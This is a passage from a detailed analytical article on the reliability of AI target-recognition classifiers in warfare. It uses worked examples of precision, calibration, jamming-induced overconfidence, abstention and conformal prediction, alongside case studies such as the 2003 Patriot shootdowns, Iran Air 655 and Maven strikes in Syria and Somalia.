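With a detection rate of 81.9% and a base rate of 1%, a precision of 95% requires a false positive rate of about 0.044%, and a precision of 99% requires about 0.0084%. The system can wrongly flag at most about 43 of the 99,000 civilian objects to reach 95% precision, and about eight to reach 99%. As targets become rarer, the allowed false positive rate falls almost in proportion to the base rate.

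| Base rate | *f* for 90% precision | *f* for 95% precision | *f* for 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.48% | 0.092% |
| 1% | 0.092% | 0.044% | 0.0084% |
| 0.1% | 0.0091% | 0.0043% | 0.00083% |

These figures assume a detection rate of 81.9%, but the clean sensor can't keep that rate while lowering its false positive rate. Doing so would require greater separation between the classes, with a k-factor of about 4.2 for 95% precision and 4.7 for 99%, compared with the present 4. Without better data, the user has to raise the threshold and miss more targets. The clean sensor reaches 95% precision with a threshold that finds 74% of targets, and 99% with one that finds 56%.

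The noisy sensor reaches 95% precision only at a threshold of about 9, where it finds six of the 1,000 targets. At 99% precision, it finds fewer than one. In bad conditions, a strict precision requirement therefore amounts to switching the system off. The people who set the requirement should know this before anyone asks them to relax it.

### Looking at the same civilians again

All the numbers so far come from a single look at each object. Surveillance drones come back every day, and some systems check every frame of video. If errors are independent from one look to the next, the chance that a civilian vehicle gets at least one flag in *n* looks is

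1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For *f* = 0.1%, that is 1% after ten looks and 3% after thirty.

The errors often aren't independent. If the classifier flags a civilian lorry today because it looks like an army lorry, it will probably flag it again tomorrow. The earlier discussion of repeated looks assumed that the clean sensor's spread comes entirely from real differences between vehicles, so the same 99 vehicles are flagged every day. The noisy sensor adds fresh noise at each look, so new vehicles keep joining the list.

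| Looks at each vehicle | Clean sensor, errors caused by the vehicles | Clean sensor, if errors were independent | Noisy sensor, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 6,060 |
| 10 | 99 | 986 | about 37,000 |
| 30 | 99 | 2,927 | about 62,000 |

Each number is a count of the civilian vehicles, out of 99,000, that have been flagged at least once. After a month of daily looks through the noisy sensor, the list would include nearly two-thirds of the civilian vehicles in the area.

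More looks help when the system averages a vehicle's readings before applying the threshold, because averaging reduces the noise. If the system instead applies the threshold to each reading and keeps every vehicle that ever crosses it, each extra look adds another chance of error. Requiring two flags before a vehicle goes on the list would cut independent errors from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but it would not protect a civilian lorry of the same model as the army's.

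Stanford's thesis weighs detection against the average time between false alarms. This interval may be a better way to describe the problem to a reviewer. If the system examines the 100,000 objects once a day, the clean sensor gives a false alarm about every 15 minutes and the noisy sensor about every 14 seconds.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Public records of real mistakes seldom contain the numbers needed for the formula, but some contain enough detail to judge whether the error came from the sensor, the classifier or the people.

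During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries, which combine a radar with launchers for anti-aircraft missiles, shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three aircrew. A Patriot also tracked another American fighter by mistake, and the fighter bombed a radar in response, according to a Fox News report on a summary by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel.

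The British aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning to a base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer with a code. The crew received no answer, and the track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

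The missing IFF reply had two possible causes. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. The RAF's board of inquiry also found that the battery lacked the codes for one type of IFF reply, possibly because it had no voice or data link to its headquarters. In either case, the missing reply was treated as evidence that the aircraft was hostile, which is also the effect when software fills in a missing feature with a typical military value.

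The original mistake was the classification, and IFF was only a safeguard. The Patriot's software classified targets by speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world. The Tornado apparently met those criteria, so the classifier worked as programmed. Criteria limited to missiles that Iraq was known to possess might have excluded the aircraft.

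A ministerial statement to the British Parliament (Hansard, 2004) lists the wide criteria and the IFF failure among several contributory factors. The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement and the training, which taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification. The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, so the crew may have had some time to wait, but a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has little reason to do so.

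The American pilot, Nathan White, was killed while returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board concluded that commanders had given the Patriots too much autonomy, that the equipment for telling friend from enemy worked poorly, and that nobody could combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reported. More operator control would have helped only if the operators had the skill to use it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

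The board still called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" because the batteries seem to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Nine missiles and two friendly aircraft give a precision of 82%, although eleven cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so the false positive rate may have been tiny. If there were 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag four friendly aircraft per missile.

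### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

The sensors had measured the aircraft correctly. The US Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them and that they had received a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the military code might have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the IFF equipment listening at that distance after the airliner had moved on. They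 blamed the false reports of a descent on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

So the error was mainly human, but the equipment made it easier to make. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

Suppose a human reviewer rejects nine of every ten false positives and never rejects a real target. Precision rises from 89% to 98.8% with the clean sensor, but from 10% to only 53% with the noisy one, because about 606 civilian objects still pass review. Both results assume that the reviewer judges as well under fire as in the trial that measured the rejection rate. The Vincennes case is a reason to doubt that assumption, because people there produced a false positive from correct data.

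### The van at Barisha

Maven contributed to a disputed strike on the night of 26 October 2019, when American special forces raided the Syrian hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Manson's book first made the software's role public.

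The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand and later part of the arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and did not know a raid was going on. The Pentagon maintains that the men were enemy combatants who showed hostile intent by driving on after warning shots.

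NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the timing of the strike from a military report that NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. The van drove 165 metres along a dark road towards American troops, who did nothing to stop it. An aircraft then fired across the road 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. At 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react before the strike.

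Other evidence against the men has weakened. A pilot took explosions after the strike as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the report could not establish what had exploded. Officials first suggested that someone in the van had fired on the helicopters, but an official later wrote in an email that nobody had. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex with whatever intelligence supported calling the men combatants, but Central Command found no record that anyone wrote it.

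Maven's detector was right in this report's terms, since a vehicle was there. No public evidence shows that a classifier labelled the vehicle military. People inferred hostile intent from the van's movement, and if Barakat's account is true, they made the false-positive error. An Airwars researcher, writing in Just Security, criticised the standards the military used in its 14-page review to reject the claim of civilian harm. A second review followed NPR's investigation, but the Pentagon never released the results.

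The software still mattered, because if it had not picked out the van, the commander might never have known about it, and the men might have driven into the troops or turned round. A better detector shows more vehicles to people who have only seconds to judge them, so it can increase the number of civilians attacked even if all its detections are correct.

Barisha, like most recorded cases, involved human error. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, the vast majority of which came from human error. Attackers overlooked signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians for combatants, often after reading hostile intent into ordinary behaviour. Sensors can contribute to these errors. For example, a red cross painted on a hospital roof may not stand out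 to a pilot using an infrared camera.

Devitt and colleagues see these figures as a reason to let software catch human mistakes. That may be right, but people chose the targets in the incidents analysed, so most of the errors would naturally be human, and the analysis can't show that software would have made fewer.

### Somalia before and after Maven

On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the broadest attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians. Their analysis compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after.

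| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The first three rows are Airwars' figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny, and the last is calculated from them. Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

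The rise in the share of harmful strikes is weaker evidence of increased risk than it looks. The share rose from about 9 of 64 strikes to a little over 30 of 153. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in four.

Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, an attack there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and deaths even without the Maven software.

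Strikes were probably already increasing before Maven. The War Horse, which also uses Airwars data, reports 19 strikes for 2016, when the Obama administration allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops. If both counts use the same definition, most of the 64 strikes "before Maven" took place in 2017.

It is also unclear how many of the 153 later strikes involved Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' own version of the article, notes that the number is classified. Kraus adds that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and only later began to benefit from it. Some of the later strikes were therefore probably planned without it.

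Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to people who say it did, including Palantir, whose spokesperson told the two organisations that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. But the same data can't show that Maven increased harm. That would require comparing strikes made with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules, and only the Pentagon has the records.

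Even a perfect count of deaths would not give the software's precision, because it would include bystanders killed beside a correctly identified militant and leave out false positives that a reviewer rejected. The 10% error reported for Lavender was a share of the people flagged, which is a different measure from the fraction of strikes that harm civilians.

The count also depends on how strictly the counter attributes a strike. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, puts civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007 at 91 to 167. The two minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 in four years, so it probably includes strikes that the older total left out. The US military's own count was far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and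 raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018. The command's internal documents for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but it accepted none of them. An error rate based on the official count would have been close to zero, with or without Maven.

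## Testing whether the confidence score can be believed

The lorry in the first section scored 0.83 for "military vehicle". If the classifier is calibrated, about 83 of every 100 objects with that score are military. A single lorry either is military or isn't, so to check this, testers need many objects whose true class they know.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Testers sort the objects into groups with similar scores and count how many in each group are actually military. The 100 vehicles from the first section fall into these groups.

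| Score for "military" | Vehicles | Really military | Share military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Below 0.2 | 69 | 1 | 1% |

A reliability diagram plots each group's share from the last column against its average score. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show that a classifier is overconfident, meaning its scores are higher than its results justify. The lorry belongs to the group with nine vehicles, of which six are military. With so few vehicles, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%, so this test can neither confirm nor refute the score of 0.83.

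The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of objects in the group) × |share classified correctly − average score|

The score here is the one for the class the classifier predicted. Suppose the 13 highest-scoring vehicles average 0.95 and the next nine average 0.75. The expected calibration error (ECE) for these 22 flagged vehicles is 13/22 × |0.92 − 0.95| + 9/22 × |0.67 − 0.75| = 0.05, where 0.92 and 0.67 are the fractions of each group classified correctly. The scores are therefore off by about five percentage points on average.

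The calibration result depends partly on where the testers draw the boundaries between groups of scores, and it is unreliable in small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the scores and the true answers, which needs no groups. The position of a detector's box needs a separate check, because both the position and the class score matter for a weapon that aims at the box. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) measures the calibration of box positions and class scores separately in driving systems, in snow and with misaligned sensors.

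### What doubled noise does to a score

In the one-feature example, with 1,000 real targets among 100,000 objects, the odds that an object with reading *x* is military are

clean sensor: (1/99) × e^(4*x* − 8)

noisy sensor: (1/99) × e^(*x* − 2)

For a reading of 5, the clean-sensor formula gives odds of about 1,640 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. If noise has doubled the standard deviation, the correct odds are about 20 to 99, or 17%. Software built for the clean sensor still reports 99.9%, because the reading is the same in both cases.

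The next table groups the 100,000 objects by the score that this software would give them.

| Score from the clean-sensor formula | Clean sensor: objects | Clean sensor: share military | Noisy sensor: objects | Noisy sensor: share military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 254 | 72% | 2,620 | 4% |
| 90% to 99% | 246 | 96% | 1,740 | 7% |
| 99% to 99.9% | 193 | 99.6% | 950 | 12% |
| Above 99.9% | 191 | 99.97% | 1,060 | 31% |

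The scores are right in every group with the clean sensor, but with the noisy one, more than two-thirds of the objects scoring above 99.9% are civilian. More than five times as many objects also score that high with the noisy sensor, so a reviewer who watches only the scores would think the system was working unusually well.

With the noisy sensor, the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 100,000 objects is only about 0.04, because the classifier correctly labels most of them "civilian" with high confidence. Over the objects it flags as "military", the ECE is 0.77. Anyone relying on these flags should therefore ask for the calibration of the flagged objects alone, measured at the base rate expected in use.

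### The Air Force test of 2021

The experimental US Air Force program mentioned earlier was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong". Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program's first data came from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. Later data came from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above.

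Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense* (13 December 2021) relayed the story, so the program is now at least five years old. Simpson gave rounded figures in a talk ("maybe about 25 percent"), and the report doesn't give the number of test images or specify whether the errors were missed missiles or false positives. The case shows that a gap of 65 percentage points has occurred in a military program, but it can't be used to estimate the gap in a current one.

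### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks can be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older and three newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on 97 altered versions of it. For 95 of these, software added one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog or blur, at one of five strengths. The older networks became more overconfident as the corruption grew. The newer ones were underconfident on the unaltered photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate on those photographs with an ECE of 0.094, while an older network was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038.

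Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations of networks. In the newer networks, this partly offset their initial underconfidence, so their ECE fell even as they made more mistakes. A low ECE under bad conditions can thus result from two offsetting errors.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers retrained networks on medical images of skin and corrupted those images. Calibration worsened along with accuracy in every network. The researchers attribute the good results on photographs to training on vast numbers of similar pictures. Military infrared and radar collections are small and specialised, so they are probably closer to the medical case. Good calibration on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a target classifier will be well calibrated.

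Results on satellite imagery are less reassuring. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks pretrained on large image collections and found that, after a shift in the data, they made high-confidence errors on an average of 9.9% of test images across 15 networks. The figure was 14% for networks pretrained on satellite images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs, so pretraining on images from the right type of sensor didn't prevent the problem.

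There is little to report for radar. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) tests a large neural network for radar on twelve benchmarks, but acknowledges that it addresses calibration only indirectly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* still lists reliable uncertainty estimates as a task for future research. The US Army has the same aim. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* describes a method meant to train networks when to signal certainty, but gives no test results.

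### Recalibration

The easiest way to fix unreliable confidence scores is to adjust them afterwards, without changing the network. Engineers run the network on labelled examples it hasn't trained on, compare its scores with the outcomes, and fit a function that converts the scores into probabilities that better match those outcomes. *CalArena* (2026) compares dozens of such methods.

The most common correction is temperature scaling. Just before its final step, a network computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. Engineers divide all the logits by a constant *T*, chosen to make the scores fit the held-out examples as well as possible. A *T* above 1 pulls the scores towards an even split between the classes. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases and maps each range of scores to the share of correct answers in that range.

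With two classes, temperature scaling can't move a score across 50%, so it never changes which class the network predicts. In the noisy example, a *T* of 4 makes the score rise with the reading at the right rate, but a reading of 5 still scores 86% when the correct score is 17%. A method that also adds a constant to the logit could fix this if engineers have enough labelled readings from the noisy sensor.

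That condition is hard to meet under jamming. If engineers correct the scores for a doubled spread and the opponent then raises it to three times the original, a reading of 5 will score 17% when the true probability is 4%. If the jamming stops, the same reading will still score 17% when the true probability is 99.9%. The base rate has to match too. If engineers recalibrate the sensor at the doubled spread on equal numbers of military and civilian objects, the reading will score 95% instead of 17%.

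Hekler's results show that recalibration can make confidence scores more or less reliable. On unaltered photographs, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But at the two highest levels of corruption, every recalibration method the team tried gave EVA, another of the newer networks, a higher ECE than leaving its scores alone. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 and 0.034. Recalibration had removed the underconfidence that would otherwise have offset the effect of the corruption.

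Roschewitz and colleagues tested 420 models on eight tasks under real changes in the data, including different hospital scanners, locations and populations. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for recalibration. The number added was about a tenth of the size of that set. This improved the calibration of single networks after a shift, but often worsened it on familiar data. More elaborate methods designed for shifts did not reliably do better. Adding the photographs is a useful precaution against unplanned changes, but the study did not test changes chosen by an opponent.

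### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and average their scores. If the networks disagree about an object, the average moves away from 0 and 1. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than the individual networks, both on familiar data and after a shift. After a shift, recalibrating each network before averaging worked better than recalibrating the average. But adding the unrelated photographs often made ensembles worse.

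Agreement within an ensemble doesn't guarantee that the confidence score is right, because the networks may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose engineers fit several clean-sensor models to different training samples. One puts the military mean at 3.9 and another at 4.1, and their standard deviations range from 0.95 to 1.05. The models all learned from clean readings, so they agree on a reading of 5, each giving it a score of at least 99.8%.

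A Bayesian method assigns a probability distribution to the many settings of a network's weights that fit the training data and averages their predictions, rather than using only the best setting. The resulting probabilities are right if the assumptions behind the distribution are right. Exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so engineers use approximations. One of them, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off each time.

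These methods account for uncertainty about what the network has learned, but usually not about whether somebody is jamming the sensor. An engineer can add this, for example by having the model allow for some chance that noise has doubled the spread and otherwise treat the sensor as clean.

| Assumed chance of doubled noise | Probability that a reading of 5 is military |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 96.5% |
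| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 17% |

Even a small chance of jamming matters, because a clean sensor would almost never give a civilian object a reading of 5. When a civilian object does get that reading, noise is nearly always the reason. But somebody has to estimate that chance, and an opponent can deliberately make the estimate wrong. The model also covers only the kinds of interference its designers thought of, so a decoy that gives a typical military reading without extra noise would still get a high score.

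### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to flag any input that doesn't resemble the training data, whatever class the network assigns it. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, tested the idea on radar images of ten types of military vehicle in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. Their method scales the feature vectors of the reference images to the same length, measures the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour, and sets a limit that 99% of these distances fall within. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its nearest neighbour lies beyond the limit. The method therefore raises a false alarm on about 1% of images from the reference distribution. There is no guarantee of how many unfamiliar images it will catch, or that the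 network will classify them correctly.

The team trained its networks on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, because that had worked best on real images. It applied the alarm to several other data sets. The table shows the range for four networks.

| Images | Share marked unfamiliar | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48% to 92% | accuracy stayed high |
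| Real, from similar angles | 16% to 32% | less accurate than on the simulated images |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82% to 96% | lower accuracy |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | no correct class available |
| Random noise | 100% | no correct class available |

The alarm flagged everything that was obviously wrong. But it flagged the simulated images, which the networks handled well, more often than the real ones from similar angles. It didn't flag most of those real images, although the networks did worse on them. At the steep angle, the network with the most alarms was also the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection can't replace measuring accuracy.

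Photographs and random noise are easy cases. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, separates "far" inputs like these from "near" ones, which belong to new classes that resemble the known ones. A local make of van missing from a military image library is a near input, and it is the kind that could cause a false positive. The survey also mentions a common measure, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". This usually means the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, not the share of civilians flagged as targets.

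Jamming can produce readings that look familiar. A reading of 5 is ordinary for a military object seen by the clean sensor, so no alarm that examines one reading at a time could detect the problem. Checking many objects together would work much better. The clean sensor flags about nine of every 1,000 objects and the noisy one about 67, a difference an operator should notice within minutes. This works for noise that affects a whole area, but it would not reveal that an opponent had altered a few readings. A sudden rise in flags could also mean that an armoured column had arrived.

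### Abstention

A classifier can also decline to answer when its score is too low. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970, according to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026). If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the classifier should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds *c*. With *c* at 0.05, it answers only when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

Chow's rule needs true probabilities, but a later method by Geifman and El-Yaniv, described in *ShiftGuard* (2026), needs only scores that tend to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Engineers run the classifier on labelled examples, try different thresholds and count the errors among the answers that score above each one. They then use a binomial confidence interval to pick a threshold that keeps the true error rate among those answers below a set limit, with a chosen probability such as 95%. The proof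 assumes that the examples and the operating data follow the same distribution.

A confidence threshold chosen for a clean sensor can fail when the sensor becomes noisier. If the clean sensor's users accept only "military" labels that score above 99.9%, they get 191 real targets and almost certainly no civilian objects. When the noise doubles, the same rule accepts about 330 real targets and 730 civilian objects. The classifier abstains less often on objects that look military, even though the added noise should make it more cautious.

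*Beyond Accuracy* found a similar problem in real networks. On clean satellite images, discarding the least confident 10% of answers improved the accuracy of the rest. As the shift grew, the improvement shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident networks, discarding those answers lowered accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports the same trend for corrupted photographs and for images of tissue from a different hospital, and recommends combining abstention with a separate check for shifts.

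Theory explains why nobody has found a complete solution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts in conditions must either assume something about the shift or allow the system to abstain. One framework, PQ learning, uses labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new. It is designed to keep errors low in the new conditions and abstentions low in the old ones, without assuming any relationship between the two. It doesn't limit abstentions in the new conditions, so a system under heavy jamming could meet the guarantee by always abstaining. That is acceptable for civilians as long as the people who lose the system's help don't start firing on weaker evidence.

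### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) set out the standard procedure in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*:

1. Run the trained classifier on *n* new labelled objects, called the calibration set.
2. For each object, calculate how badly its true label fits, as 1 minus the score the classifier gave that label.
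3. Choose the permitted share of errors, α, sort the *n* results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off *q*.
4. For a new object, put every label into the set for which 1 minus the score is at most *q*.

The set then contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier's sets are often uninformative. A system can act on sets with exactly one label and pass all others to a person, including empty sets, which suggest the object fits neither class. That person can be wrong too, so Singh and colleagues add the reviewer's error rate to the penalty for abstaining.

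The guarantee doesn't require normally distributed data, but it does require the calibration objects and the new object to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the calibration objects came from a clear day and the new one comes from a jammed sensor, they aren't exchangeable, and the guarantee no longer limits the error rate.

Statisticians can repair the guarantee for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration objects that resemble the new data. Patel and Jung, whose experiment appears below, cite this method. It assumes that only the mix of readings has changed, and that a given reading still implies the same probability that an object is military. That might hold if a drone moves to a district with more lorries, but it doesn't hold for the doubled noise, which lowers the probability for a reading of 5 from 99.9% to 17%.

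### Why an average guarantee can fail civilians

Even without jamming, the standard guarantee applies only to the average across all objects. Suppose an army's calibration set has 950 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones. A system that includes the right label for every military vehicle and for none of the civilian ones still reaches 95% coverage.

The one-feature example is a less extreme case. Suppose the sensor is noisy, the noise is modelled correctly, and the classifier is trained and calibrated on data that are 95% military. With a permitted error of 10%, the procedure above gives a set that includes the correct label for 94% of military objects and 9% of civilian ones, which averages to the guaranteed 90%. About 34% of civilian objects get a set containing only "military", and most of the others get an empty set. If the system acts on single labels, its false positive rate is therefore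 about 34%, even though the guarantee still holds for data with the same mix.

Researchers in other fields have measured the same effect. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) applied prediction sets with a 90% guarantee to chemical data. For the rarer class, the sets contained the right label 64.8% of the time on one dataset, 38.9% on another and 4.2% on a third. Singh and colleagues ran 3,150 tests on 15 datasets from finance, medicine and industry, and in the worst cases this figure fell below 1%.

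The remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each class. In Singh's tests, this raised the rarer class's coverage by 61.7 percentage points on average. In the example with 95% military data, it lowers the false positive rate from 34% to the permitted 10%. If users permit a 0.1% error rate for civilian objects, the clean sensor's cut-off is a reading of about 3.09, the same threshold as in the earlier sections. Conformal prediction doesn't find more targets than that threshold would, but it sets the threshold from a finite sample and guarantees the error rate. Doubled noise still breaks that guarantee, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 6.1%.

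*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the minimum number of examples for a separate cut-off as 1/α − 1, which is 999 civilian objects for an α of 0.1%. With fewer, the procedure puts "civilian" into every set, so the system never returns "military" alone. This failure is safe, but users might be tempted to raise α to avoid it.

The guarantee for civilians is also an average over all kinds of civilian. If lorries are a tenth of civilian vehicles, a system can wrongly exclude "civilian" for 10% of lorries and for no other vehicle, and still meet a guarantee of at most 1% error. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a comparable case in which a 90% guarantee provides 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for black patients. Calibrating separately for each group would help, but the rarest groups have the fewest examples to calibrate on.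 *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a useful guarantee for each individual input is generally impossible. A reviewer therefore can't treat "99.9% coverage" as a statement about the particular lorry on the screen.

### Moving a threshold from one condition to another

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) directly tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition performs as expected in another. The experiment concerned cars, not weapons. It used two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, to study detectors for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

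Each detector combined four networks and reported a car only if at least three of them found it. The researchers calculated two measures of uncertainty, one from how much the networks' boxes disagreed and one from their confidence that a car was there. Software rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The researchers wanted wrong detections to make up no more than 1% of those accepted in an average frame. They set this limit before seeing any results, along with stricter limits of 0.1% and 0.01% and looser ones of 5% and 10% for exploration.

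They chose thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another, using a statistical method that limits the chance of a wrong verdict. They then applied each threshold unchanged between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between the two collections, in both directions. Each test could show that the target was met, show that it was missed, or be inconclusive.

The answer depended on what counted as an independent observation. When Patel and Jung counted each frame as one, 168 of 240 outcomes were decisive. At the 1% limit, a threshold based on box disagreement failed in all five random splits of the data when moved from nuScenes to KITTI, and some thresholds failed when the distance changed. Rain caused no failures at that limit. At the 10% limit, moving from clear weather to rain made at least one of the two measures fail in four or more of the five splits,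 as did moving from near to far.

Thresholds that met the 1% limit after a move accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. One accepted almost none, since a detector can meet an error limit by rejecting nearly everything. A supplier's claim that its system keeps to an error limit in rain therefore needs to include the share of real objects the system still reports.

The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of how well a score separates right from wrong answers, did not reflect the higher error rate in rain. For the confidence-based score, it rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. But the share of wrong detections before any rejection rose from 33% to 42%, and the share among accepted detections in an average frame rose from 9% to 17% at the threshold chosen for the 10% limit. The score ranked detections as well as before, but more of them were wrong, and the wrong ones were spread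 differently over the frames. Rain may not be the cause, because the rainy and clear recordings also differed in location and traffic.

These results assume that neighbouring frames are independent, but frames half a second apart show nearly the same scene. When the researchers counted whole recordings instead of frames, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decisive, and all five showed that the loosest limit was met. At the 1% limit, the method needs at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it, even if no accepted detection is wrong. The nuScenes test data had 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain.

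The error rates don't carry over to target classifiers, because the detectors looked only for cars and a "wrong" detection could be a badly placed box around a real one. Testing a target classifier would still require recordings from each condition, including flights through the opponent's own jamming, just as testing the car detectors required recordings of drives in the rain. An army is unlikely to have several hundred independent recordings of such flights before a war.

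## Setting the certainty required before force is used

Even if a classifier is calibrated, one in 20 of the vehicles scoring 0.95 is civilian, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. The law of armed conflict has rules on doubt and on checking targets, but neither those rules nor the best-known military policies set a percentage.

### The presumption of civilian status

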